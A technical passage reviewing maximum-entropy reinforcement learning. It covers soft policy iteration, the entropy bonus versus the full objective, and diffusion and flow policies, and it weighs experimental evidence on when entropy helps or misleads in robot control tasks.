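$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Define the Boltzmann policy as $\pi^*(a) = \exp(Q(a)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z=\int \exp(Q(a)/\beta)\,da$ makes the probabilities add up to one (for discrete actions, $Z$ is a sum). Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \beta\log\pi^*(a) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $F$ gives

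$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi^*(a) + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\pi(a)\big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The Boltzmann policy is therefore the unique maximiser. It achieves the value $\beta\log Z$, which is the soft value in soft Q-learning.

With two actions worth 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann policy takes the better action with probability 0.731. Its expected value is 0.731 and its entropy is 0.582, for a total of 1.313. Always taking the better action gives a total of 1, and choosing each action with equal probability gives 1.193.

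Even when a policy class cannot represent $\pi^*$, maximising $F$ within it means finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence to the Boltzmann policy.

### Soft policy iteration

In a task with many time steps, the action-values depend on how the agent behaves later, so they change whenever the policy does. *Soft Actor-Critic* handles this with soft policy iteration, which alternates between two stages.

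The evaluation step holds the policy fixed and computes its soft action-values by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so $V(s)$ is the average action-value plus $\beta$ times the entropy in that state. This amounts to ordinary policy evaluation with the next state's entropy added to the reward, so the standard convergence proof applies.

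The improvement step then replaces the policy in each state with the member of the policy class $\Pi$ that has the smallest KL divergence to the Boltzmann policy for the new $Q$. This step can never lower the soft values. The old policy belongs to $\Pi$, so the new one must score at least as well on $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\big] \ge V_{\text{old}}(s).$$

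The inequality means that using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as using the old one throughout. Applying it again at each later state replaces the old policy with the new one step by step, without reducing the value. The soft values therefore rise or stay the same in every round. Because they are bounded, they converge, and *Soft Actor-Critic* proves that their limit is the soft value of the best policy in $\Pi$.

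Suppose an agent can either stop, which ends the episode with no reward, or continue, which earns 0.2 and brings it back to the same choice. Let $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=1$. If the agent starts by choosing each option with equal probability, the soft value of continuing is 1.75, so the improved policy continues with probability 0.85. Two more rounds raise that probability to 0.98 and then 0.99996. Continuing forever also earns the most reward, a return of 20.

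The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, exact values, and a KL divergence minimised separately in every state. An algorithm that stores each state's policy in a table can meet these conditions. A neural network shares its weights between states, so a change that improves the policy in one state may make it worse in another.

### Where the two methods end

Training with an entropy bonus also leads to a Boltzmann policy, but one based on different values. Tang and Agrawal set out the comparison in an appendix:

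$$\text{bonus:}\quad \pi(a|s)\propto\exp\big(Q^\pi(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad\qquad \text{objective:}\quad \pi(a|s)\propto\exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

The bonus in effect solves the single-state problem above in every state, but with the ordinary action-values $Q^\pi$ in place of soft ones.

The two doors, with one exit behind the left and four behind the right, show how this works. Suppose that every exit earns a reward of 1, with $\beta = 0.5$ and no discounting. The ordinary value of each room is 1, so the bonus favours neither door. The soft values are

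$$V_{\text{left}} = 0.5\log e^{1/0.5} = 1, \qquad V_{\text{right}} = 0.5\log\big(4e^{1/0.5}\big) = 1 + 0.5\log 4 \approx 1.69 .$$

Under the full objective, the odds of choosing the right door are $\exp(0.69/0.5) = 4$ to 1, which gives the same 20/80 split as before.

At this value of $\beta$, the three additional exits are equivalent to 0.69 of reward. If the left exit gave a reward of 1.69 instead of 1, an agent trained on the full objective would choose the doors equally often and average a reward of 1.35. An agent trained with the bonus would go left 80% of the time and average 1.55. The first agent gives up about 0.2 of reward to keep more routes in use.

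A further difference is that the bonus can have more than one end point. The values $Q^\pi$ depend on the policy that they are supposed to determine, and Tang and Agrawal acknowledge that the resulting equation may not have a unique solution. The stop-or-continue task is an example. If the agent continues with probability $p$, the ordinary value of continuing is $0.2/(1-0.99p)$, so a stationary point of the bonus must satisfy

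$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.99p}.$$

This has three solutions: $p\approx0.63$, $p\approx0.93$ and a value just below 1. An agent that starts by choosing evenly settles at 0.63 and earns about 0.33 per episode, although it could earn 20. It keeps stopping because continuing seems barely worthwhile when it is likely to stop soon afterwards. The full objective has a single solution because the soft update always brings any two different sets of values closer together.

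This example favours the full objective only when the entropy coefficient is large. When $\beta$ is below about 0.69, the poor solution disappears and an agent trained with the bonus also learns to continue. The full objective carries the opposite risk, since an agent that collects entropy at every step may continue when stopping would earn more reward.

### Whether the bonus is greedier

The methods also differ in how they summarise the next state's action-values when they update those of the current state. The table shows four rules for two actions worth 1 and 0, with $\beta=1$.

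| Rule | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (ordinary Q-learning) | $\max_a Q(a)$ | 1 |
| Boltzmann average (bonus) | $\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,Q(a)$ | 0.731 |
| Log-sum-exp (full objective) | $\beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\beta)$ | 1.313 |
| Normalised log-sum-exp | $\beta\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\beta)\big)$ | 0.620 |

Tang and Agrawal rank the maximum first, the bonus second and the full objective last, and conclude that the bonus is "greedier" than the full objective, though less greedy than ordinary Q-learning. This ranking holds only if the full objective's operator, log-sum-exp, includes the factor $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. They include that factor in their proof but not in their definition. Without it, log-sum-exp comes first, because a sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term.

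The discrepancy arises because log-sum-exp equals the Boltzmann average plus $\beta$ times the entropy of $\pi^*$, and this entropy is never negative for discrete actions. The normalised rule equals the Boltzmann average minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the uniform distribution, so it never exceeds the Boltzmann average. For continuous actions, the two rules differ by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the action space's volume. With eight action components that each range from −1 to 1, the difference is about $5.5\beta$ at every step.

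Normalising can change what the agent learns, because it rewards a policy for being close to uniform over the available actions, however many there are. In the original two-door example, both rooms have a value of 1 under the normalised rule, and the agent chooses evenly between them, as it does under the bonus. If the left room also had four exits but three of them carried a very large penalty, the split would be 20/80 again. In most robot-control tasks the action range is the same in every state. Normalising then only subtracts a constant from the reward at each step, which matters if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Under either rule, the bonus is still greedy in Haarnoja and Levine's sense, since it ignores entropy at later states.

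### Soft Q-learning and the Stein sampler

Soft Q-learning applies the log-sum-exp rule directly. It learns the best achievable soft values, whereas soft policy iteration evaluates the current policy and then improves it.

The agent estimates the integral in the soft value by drawing actions from a known distribution $q$ and averaging $\exp(Q/\beta)/q$. A uniform $q$ is simple but works poorly when actions have many components. The closer $q$ is to the Boltzmann policy, the less the terms vary, and if the two were identical, a single sample would give the exact integral.

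To sample from the Boltzmann policy, the agent trains a network $a=f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)$ by Stein variational gradient descent. For each sampled action $a$, the method computes a direction of movement from the other samples $a'$:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\kappa(a',a)\,\nabla_{a'}Q(s,a') + \beta\,\nabla_{a'}\kappa(a',a)\big].$$

The kernel $\kappa$ is usually a Gaussian bump, close to 1 for nearby actions and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term pulls actions towards better ones and the second pushes them apart, as *S$^2$AC* (2024) explains. The agent then uses the chain rule to adjust the network's weights, as in the pathwise gradient but with $\Delta(a)$ in place of the slope of $Q$. This requires the gradient of $Q$ at the sampled actions but not the policy's density.

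If the batch contains only one sample, the second term vanishes and the first becomes plain gradient ascent on $Q$. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* points out that the method then closely resembles deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single action for each state.

DDPG is also the baseline in the 2017 experiments. It has neither a multi-modal policy nor an entropy term, so soft Q-learning's better results on tasks with several good options cannot show that future entropy was responsible. A comparison with an agent that had the same sampler and an ordinary critic would have been more informative.

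### Soft actor-critic's simpler policy

*Soft Actor-Critic* identifies a weakness in this design: whether soft Q-learning converges depends on how closely the sampling network matches the Boltzmann policy. The newer algorithm keeps future entropy in the critic but gives up the general sampler. It trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\varepsilon}\big[\beta\log\pi_\theta(a|s) - Q(s,a)\big], \qquad a=f_\theta(s,\varepsilon),$$

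which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence to the Boltzmann policy, apart from a constant. The gradient uses the slope of $Q$ at each sampled action, but it also needs the log-density of the action, so the policy must have a density that the agent can compute.

The usual choice is a Gaussian sample $u$ squashed into the allowed range by $a=\tanh(u)$. If $\mu(u|s)$ is the Gaussian density, the change of variables gives

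$$\log\pi(a|s) = \log\mu(u|s) - \sum_j\log\big(1-\tanh^2(u_j)\big).$$

The squashed Gaussian is technically a flow policy with one very simple layer, which leaves the action components independent. Each component normally has one peak, but squashing a wide Gaussian can produce two. For a mean of zero, this happens when the standard deviation is above about 0.71.

On simulated robots, soft actor-critic learned faster than soft Q-learning and reached higher returns. This shows that an agent can benefit from the maximum-entropy framework without closely matching the Boltzmann policy. It doesn't prove that expressive policies are useless, because the two algorithms also train their critics differently.

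Another experiment compared soft actor-critic with a version that had a deterministic policy and no entropy terms. The two performed about equally well on every task except the hardest, a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, where the deterministic version's results varied widely between runs. This supports training a stochastic policy with entropy, but the experiment removed entropy from the policy update and the critic together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

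The algorithm was also sensitive to the balance between reward and entropy. In the experiments $\beta$ stayed at 1, and the rewards were multiplied by 5 for the four simpler robots and by 10 or 20 for the humanoids. This is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the rewards when they were too small, and it became almost deterministic early on and got stuck in poor solutions when they were too large. For evaluation, the agent took the mean action instead of sampling one from the policy, which generally earned more reward.

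### Diffusion policies and weighted noise

Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, return to expressive policies with MaxEntDP, an algorithm that uses a diffusion policy instead of a Gaussian. They reason that soft policy iteration finds the best policy only within the chosen policy class, so a richer class should let the agent get closer to the true Boltzmann policy. When $Q$ has several peaks, a Gaussian tends to concentrate on the highest one and neglect others that are nearly as good.

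A diffusion model learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ in a noisy action $x = c\,a + d\,\varepsilon$, where $a$ is a clean action and $c^2+d^2=1$. To generate an action, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. The usual training procedure requires clean examples from the target distribution, but a reinforcement learning agent has no examples from the Boltzmann policy, only an estimate of $Q$.

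Dong and colleagues get around this by working backwards from $x$. They draw $K$ noise values $\varepsilon_i$, calculate the clean action $a_i=(x-d\,\varepsilon_i)/c$ that each would imply, and give more weight to noise values that imply better actions:

$$\hat\varepsilon(x) = \sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\beta)}{\sum_j\exp(Q(s,a_j)/\beta)}.$$

The network learns to predict $\hat\varepsilon(x)$. Suppose $x=0$, $c=0.8$ and $d=0.6$, and the sampled noise values are 1 and −1. These give clean actions of −0.75 and 0.75. If those actions have values 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the predicted noise is −0.76. Removing this noise moves the action from 0 to 0.57, towards the better action.

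MaxEntDP therefore matches its noise prediction to that of the Boltzmann policy at every noise level. It uses the values of $Q$ at sampled actions but not their gradients. The estimate has some bias, which shrinks as $K$ grows. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Dong and colleagues replaced their weighting with two methods based on the gradient of $Q$. With those methods, returns rose at first and then fluctuated, and the training targets were much noisier.

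MaxEntDP beat soft actor-critic on four of six robot tasks and matched it on the other two. Part of this advantage may come from how the two methods act after training, since MaxEntDP samples several actions and takes the one with the highest $Q$, whereas soft actor-critic takes the mean of its Gaussian.

### Combining values and gradients

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Reverse Flow Matching*, prove that weighting noise by values and averaging gradients of $Q$ are two ways to estimate the same quantity. Given a noisy action $x$, the probability density of the noise that produced it is

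$$q(\varepsilon|x) \propto \rho_0(\varepsilon)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\, Q\big(s,\tfrac{x-d\varepsilon}{c}\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the original noise density. The network should predict the average noise under $q$. For any smooth density that vanishes far away, the gradient of its logarithm averages to zero. If the noise is standard normal, that gradient is $-\varepsilon - \frac{d}{c\beta}\nabla_a Q$, and so

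$$\mathbb{E}_q[\varepsilon] = -\frac{d}{c\,\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_a Q].$$

The method of Dong and colleagues estimates the left side, and the gradient-based methods estimate the right side. Mixing the two estimates with weights $1-\eta$ and $\eta$ leaves the average unchanged, so Li and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the variance. In the simplest case, with one action component and a quadratic $Q$, a suitable $\eta$ reduces the variance to zero.

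They use the result to train a flow policy that carries noise to an action along a continuous path. They match the velocity along that path to the Boltzmann policy. MaxEntDP keeps actions within bounds by truncating the sampled noise. Li and colleagues argue that truncation can distort the path, so they squash the final output with tanh and correct the target density for the squashing.

Their method was the only one tested that did consistently well on all eight control tasks, in a comparison that included soft actor-critic and MaxEntDP. Their policy took ten steps to produce an action, while the diffusion policies took twenty.

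### Generating an action in one step

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift, Then Spread*, avoid the repeated steps altogether. Their policy is a blackbox network that produces an action in a single pass. Without a density to work with, they follow the movement of a cloud of sampled actions. If the cloud follows the steepest route towards a higher $F$, its density changes with training time $\tau$ according to

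$$\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial\tau} = -\nabla_a\cdot(\pi\,\nabla_a Q) + \beta\,\nabla_a^2\pi .$$

The first term moves every action in the direction that increases $Q$. The second is ordinary diffusion, which is equivalent to adding a little random noise to each action. An algorithm can do both on samples without knowing $\pi$.

Each training cycle has a "Drift" step and a "Spread" step. In Drift, the agent moves its sampled actions a small distance $h$ along the gradient of $Q$ and trains the network to produce the moved actions from the same noise inputs. In Spread, it adds noise with variance $2\beta h$ to each component and trains the network to match the wider distribution. Ordinary regression would fail in Spread, because the added noise averages to zero and the network would learn to ignore it. Luo and colleagues therefore minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance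 between two distributions using only samples from each.

For example, if $Q(a)=-a^2/2$, the Boltzmann policy is a Gaussian with variance $\beta$. Drift multiplies every action by $1-h$, which alone would eventually shrink the variance to zero, but Spread widens the distribution again. The variance settles at $\beta/(1-h/2)$, which is about 5% too large when $h=0.1$ and approaches $\beta$ as $h$ shrinks.

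Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the critic is fixed and the fitting is perfect at every cycle, the policy converges to the Boltzmann policy as the steps become small and training continues indefinitely. In practice the algorithm takes only one optimisation step for each part and the critic keeps changing, so the theorem justifies the design but does not guarantee that the trained agent will reach that policy. On five simulated robots, the method had the highest average normalised return of the fourteen tested. It needed 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 1.24 for DIME, a diffusion method with sixteen steps.

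### Entropy in the critic

These newer algorithms differ on whether the critic should count future entropy, the same question that divides the maximum-entropy school from Tang and Agrawal. MaxEntDP's critic counts it, using a numerical approximation to the policy's log-density. When Dong and colleagues removed entropy from the critic and left the policy update unchanged, returns fell and varied more. This evidence is more relevant than the earlier comparisons with deterministic agents because it isolates the effect of future entropy in an agent with an expressive policy.

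This finding conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, who made the same change to soft actor-critic and found no loss. Future entropy may matter more for policies that can use several good options. The entropy coefficient could also explain the difference, because the best $\beta$ may differ between a critic that counts future entropy and one that doesn't.

Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both present their methods as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but they train the critic on reward alone. They train the policy towards $\exp(Q/\beta)$ with the ordinary $Q$, which is the target that the entropy bonus produces. Because the critic leaves out entropy, they do not need to compute the density of an action. Both methods did better overall than MaxEntDP in their own tests. Those tests do not isolate the effect of future entropy, because the methods also changed the policy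 and how it is trained. However, they show that an expressive policy can perform very well without future entropy, as Tang and Agrawal proposed in 2018.

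## The view that simple policies suffice and entropy can mislead

Tang and Agrawal's proposal combines an expressive policy with an entropy term. Sceptics argue that a Gaussian policy usually achieves as much reward as a more flexible one, and that an agent rewarded for entropy may learn the wrong behaviour.

If an agent observes the full state and its objective is reward alone, it normally has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. A Gaussian policy can approximate it by shrinking its standard deviation, so it can represent a near-optimal solution without extra flexibility. A more expressive policy might still make a good solution easier to find, but this has to be tested by experiment.

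### Returns in the 2018 experiments

Tang and Agrawal worried that expressive policies might be harder to train because they have more parameters. They tested this on four simulated robots. The table gives approximate average returns.

| Task | Steps (millions) | Gaussian, PPO | Flow, PPO | Deterministic, DDPG | Soft Q-learning | Blackbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2130 | 1640 | 1100 | 1500 | 1880 |
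| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1590 | 4000 | 6500 | 8000 | 6560 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3800 | 3000 | 1600 | 2100 | 2450 |
| Ant | 10 | 4440 | 2500 | 200 | 2000 | 2070 |

The Gaussian policy beat the flow policy on three of the four tasks, by about 30% on Hopper, 27% on Walker2d and 78% on Ant. On HalfCheetah it got stuck in a poor gait, and the flow policy scored two and a half times as high. A second comparison, after one million steps, was similar. The Gaussian led by 2300 to 1880 on Hopper and 3500 to 1980 on Walker2d, the flow policy led by 2200 to 1900 on HalfCheetah, and the two tied on a pendulum task.

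Tang and Agrawal set $\beta=0$ on these tasks, so the PPO columns test the policy class without entropy regularisation. They provide no evidence that more expressive policies raise returns in general, and making the flow larger didn't reliably help. But the Gaussian figures come from OpenAI's implementation of PPO, and the table has no measure of spread, so the smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

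The blackbox policy learned from stored experience, as DDPG and soft Q-learning do, so these are its closest comparisons. It performed at least as well as DDPG on every task, but that could be a benefit of acting randomly at all, since DDPG's policy is deterministic. Compared with soft Q-learning, which also has an expressive policy, it performed clearly better on Hopper, worse on HalfCheetah and only slightly better on the other two tasks.

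### Flow policies in imitation learning

The most thorough case against multi-modality comes from imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations without receiving a reward. Flow and diffusion policies are popular there, and a common explanation is that they can represent conflicting demonstrations. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that predicts the average action will drive into it.

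*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by comparing flow policies with regression policies, which output a single action, on 28 benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given the flow policy a better network, so this one used the same networks for both and fed the regression policy zeros in place of noise. The flow policy was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand precision, such as inserting a part.

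They then looked for multiple modes in three ways:

- They sampled many actions in states where two choices were equally good. In Push-T, for example, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The samples formed a single cluster.
- They replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If there had been two separate peaks, the average would have fallen between them. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precision task.
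- They collected new demonstrations for Tool-Hang from a deterministic policy, so that no two could conflict. The flow policy still won, by 72% to 64%. With the original human demonstrations it had won by 78% to 58%.

Pan and colleagues reasonably conclude from the third test that multi-modality cannot explain the whole advantage. However, the lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variety in the demonstrations may explain a good part of it. They suggest that clear modes are rare because demonstrations are sparse. Two conflicting actions seldom occur at nearly the same observation, so a deterministic network can fit both by switching quickly from one to the other as the observation changes.

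Their own explanation is that a flow policy computes its action in several steps and that training corrects each step. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps. The first makes a guess, and the second refines it. During training, the second step sees the demonstrated action mixed with a little noise, so it learns to correct imperfect guesses. The finished policy, which is deterministic, roughly matched the flow policy overall. On ten long household tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Adding noise without the second step was no better than regression, and adding the second step without noise was worse.

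These results don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data instead of learning from fixed demonstrations, so the shape of its policy affects what it discovers. Peaks in its policy can also come from the critic and the entropy term, which imitation lacks. Pan and colleagues limit their claim to imitation and leave the question open for reinforcement learning. But their experiments show that a diffusion policy can beat a simpler one because it does more computation, even if its action distribution has a single peak.

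### Newer comparisons with Gaussian policies

More recently, Yang and colleagues compared PolicyFlow, which uses an expressive policy, with PPO, which uses a Gaussian one, on eight simulated robotics tasks, keeping almost all of PPO's settings. On five tasks the difference was not statistically significant. On a quadcopter task, for example, PPO scored 141.8 and PolicyFlow 141.0. PolicyFlow scored significantly higher on the other three, a navigation task and two humanoid tasks (p < 0.01), and Yang and colleagues describe it as matching or surpassing PPO throughout. But PolicyFlow also has its own entropy term, so these three gains may not be due to the policy class alone. Each training iteration took up to twice as long with PolicyFlow as with PPO.

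Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2026), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, report more consistent gains. They treat each denoising step as a separate decision, which lets them convert existing algorithms to diffusion policies, in this case PPO, WPO and REPPO (the algorithm from *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*). Over twelve control tasks, each diffusion version beat its Gaussian original on average. The largest gains came on hopping, finger-spinning and swing-up tasks with sparse rewards. Entropy contributed little to these gains, as the diffusion version of PPO did only slightly better on average than a similar method without an entropy term.

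On Push-T, the diffusion version of REPPO succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and the Gaussian version in 84.5%, averaged over three training runs. In one run examined more closely, the Gaussian policy failed mainly where the better direction for turning the block switches from clockwise to anticlockwise. At the two starting angles tested there, it succeeded less than 2% of the time, while the diffusion policy succeeded more than 99% of the time and used both directions. Pan and colleagues did not find multiple modes on Push-T when the policy learned from demonstrations, so a more expressive policy can help with the same kind of task in one setting and not in the other.

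Part of the advantage of diffusion policies may come from extra computation. When Sanokowski and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps from two to eight on a humanoid walking task, the return rose from 21.1 to 28.3 with REPPO, from −1.9 to 31.7 with PPO and from −1.6 to 18.0 with WPO. Two steps are already enough to produce an action distribution with several peaks, although more steps can also fit a complicated distribution more closely.

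The largest comparison is by Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, who ran 63 environments with ten training runs each. Their diffusion policy had four groups of tasks:

- On standard control tasks, it learned slightly faster than Gaussian REPPO.
- On tabletop manipulation, the two performed similarly.
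- On humanoid walking, it learned faster at first, but REPPO finished slightly ahead. Drawing 16 actions and taking the one the critic rated highest put the diffusion policy in front. A Gaussian policy could use the same trick, so that gain says little about the shape of the distribution.
- On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid must use its whole body to handle objects, it won by a large margin without the trick.

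The extra cost was small on demanding simulations. A full training iteration for one humanoid took about 5% longer than with REPPO.

Together, these experiments support a modest version of the sceptics' claim. A Gaussian policy gets about as much reward as an expressive one on many routine tasks, but clearly less on some harder ones, including whole-body manipulation and Push-T.

### A choice between two rooms

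The sceptics' second argument is that the maximum-entropy objective can favour the worse choice. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give a small example of this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*.

An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good room and any other number to a bad room. In the good room it picks again, and earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 but −20 otherwise. In the bad room every number earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good room and pick a number near zero.

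With $\beta=1$, the soft values of the rooms are

$$V_{\text{good}} = \log\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big)\approx -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big)\approx -0.31 .$$

The bad room has the higher soft value. Its reward is lower by 2, but the agent can act completely at random there, spreading its actions over a width of 2 instead of 0.2, which adds $\log 10\approx2.30$ of entropy. Discounting by 0.99 gives values of −0.603 for choosing the good room and −0.304 for choosing the bad one, as in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The Boltzmann policy therefore enters the bad room 57% of the time. The appendix leaves the final reward undiscounted, and discounting it as well changes the values to −0.62 and −0.30 and the share to 58%.

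The result depends heavily on the entropy coefficient. At $\beta=0.1$ the extra entropy is worth only 0.23 of reward, the soft values become 0.84 and −0.93, and the odds in favour of the good room are about 40 million to one. The preference switches at $\beta = 2/\log 10\approx0.87$. In general, the optimal policy under the full objective gives up at most $\beta$ times its additional entropy in reward, compared with any other policy. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive $\beta$ one can choose the bad room's reward so that the agent prefers that room. At $\beta=0.2$, any value between 0.54 and 1 would do.

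Soft actor-critic trained on the problem with $\beta=1$ did much worse than the exact Boltzmann policy. Its Gaussian settled in the middle of the bad half, and almost every episode failed. The exact policy would have chosen the good room 43% of the time, for an average reward of about −0.15. The best plan earns 1, and the trained agent earned about −1. Both the objective and the policy class therefore contribute to the failure.

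The Gaussian does harm at two points. In the good room, the ideal policy spreads evenly over the safe interval. A Gaussian has tails, so the penalty of −20 forces it to become very narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.027 in the trained agent. This lowers its entropy and therefore the good room's soft value. From the means and widths that Zhang and colleagues report, the discounted soft values come to about −1.19 for the good room and −0.31 for the bad room. (They print −1.696 and −0.485, which don't match those widths.) A Boltzmann choice between these values would pick the bad room 71% of the time. But a Gaussian also makes the first choice, and because it cannot easily split its probability between the two halves, it moves to the half with the higher value.

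PPO solved the problem with a Gaussian policy and no entropy term. An entropy bonus would also do reasonably well. The ordinary action-values are 0.99 for the good half and −0.99 for the bad half, so at $\beta=1$ the Boltzmann policy based on them chooses the good room 88% of the time. The problem arises when the action-values also include future entropy.

### Adding traps to any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example with a construction that they call an entropic bifurcation extension. It takes an existing task and a chosen state $s$, and inserts a new state before each state $s'$ that can follow $s$. In the inserted state, one interval of actions, of length $L_1$, leads on to $s'$. Another, of length $L_2$, leads to a dead end with a reward that the designer can choose. If these options have action-values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the soft value of the inserted state is

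$$V = \beta\log\big(L_1 e^{Q_1/\beta} + L_2 e^{Q_2/\beta}\big).$$

By adjusting the two lengths and the reward at the dead end, the designer can give $V$ any value.

The proof then works backwards from the policy that the designer wants the agent to adopt in $s$. A policy $\pi$ is optimal under the full objective if the action-values are

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a|s) + V(s).$$

The designer sets the inserted states to produce these values. The soft value of $s$ stays the same, so behaviour elsewhere in the task does not change. A small reward for continuing to $s'$ cancels the effect of the extra time step, so an agent that maximises only reward acts as before. Repeating this at every state yields a task in which the maximum-entropy policy is the worst possible one, while the original best policy still earns the highest return.

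The theorem needs a qualification, because the designer cannot impose an arbitrary policy. If two actions in $s$ earn the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, they have the same soft value whatever the designer inserts, so the agent must choose them equally often. This matters less in continuous control, because different actions usually lead to at least slightly different states.

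The theorem proves that traps can exist at any entropy coefficient $\beta$, even with perfect learning and unlimited exploration, but not that they are common. The trap's designer knows $\beta$ in advance and can make the dead end's action interval as long as necessary, whereas a real robot usually has the same action range in every state.

Even so, the entropy available in a real task can be large. Suppose a quadrotor can stay on course only by keeping each of its four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range, but can use the full range once it has drifted away. Drifting can then increase entropy by as much as $4\log10\approx9.2$ per step, which is equivalent to 1.84 of reward at $\beta=0.2$. In Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor task, the penalty for being off target is 5 per unit of distance, so the extra entropy would offset the penalty for being about 0.37 units further away.

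### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in three control tasks. A fast wheeled vehicle had to steer back onto a curved track, a quadrotor had to follow a straight path, and a four-legged robot had to walk. They trained soft actor-critic with $\beta=0.2$ and PPO with no entropy term, using five random seeds. PPO did better on all three tasks. Soft actor-critic's result on the quadrotor task depended on how precise the control had to be. It learned a simplified version in which the agent set only thrust and pitch, but failed when the agent had to control all four rotors.

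PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison doesn't show whether entropy caused the difference. For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic without entropy on the data that soft actor-critic had collected. At one point when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft critic gave higher values to a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course, whereas the ordinary critic gave higher values to a small region in which the vehicle braked and steered back, as PPO had learned to do. The data from soft actor-critic therefore contained enough information to find the better action.

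They then built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two critics at several sampled actions in each state. The policy learns from the soft critic as usual where the two largely agree, and from the ordinary critic where they disagree. The table gives average returns and standard deviations, including those for soft Q-learning with the same change.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
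|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, $\beta=0.2$ | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatically tuned $\beta$ | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

Switching critics improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Tuning a single $\beta$ for all states helped on the vehicle but worsened results on the quadrotor, which suggests that the right weight on entropy varies from state to state. The evidence is still weak, because with five runs per method, SAC-AdaEnt's lead over soft actor-critic is only about 1.5 standard errors on the vehicle and 2 on the quadrotor.

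SAC-AdaEnt still uses entropy in states where it switches to the ordinary critic, because there it becomes an entropy-bonus method. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the full objective than against Tang and Agrawal's bonus. It also agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that soft actor-critic performs no worse without entropy in its critic.

### Where the same effect helps

Soft actor-critic beat PPO on Zhang and colleagues' other three tasks, which they attribute to the same distortion of values. They do not conclude that maximum-entropy methods are unsuitable for control. In one of these tasks, an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal directly behind it. Moving straight ahead earns reward at first, so PPO's Gaussian stayed centred in front of the wall and grew narrower, making the agent even less likely to find a way round. The soft critic favoured actions towards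 the two ends of the wall, and soft actor-critic reached the goal. On Hopper, entropy led the robot to lean forward, which looked unrewarding at that stage of training but later allowed it to earn more reward.

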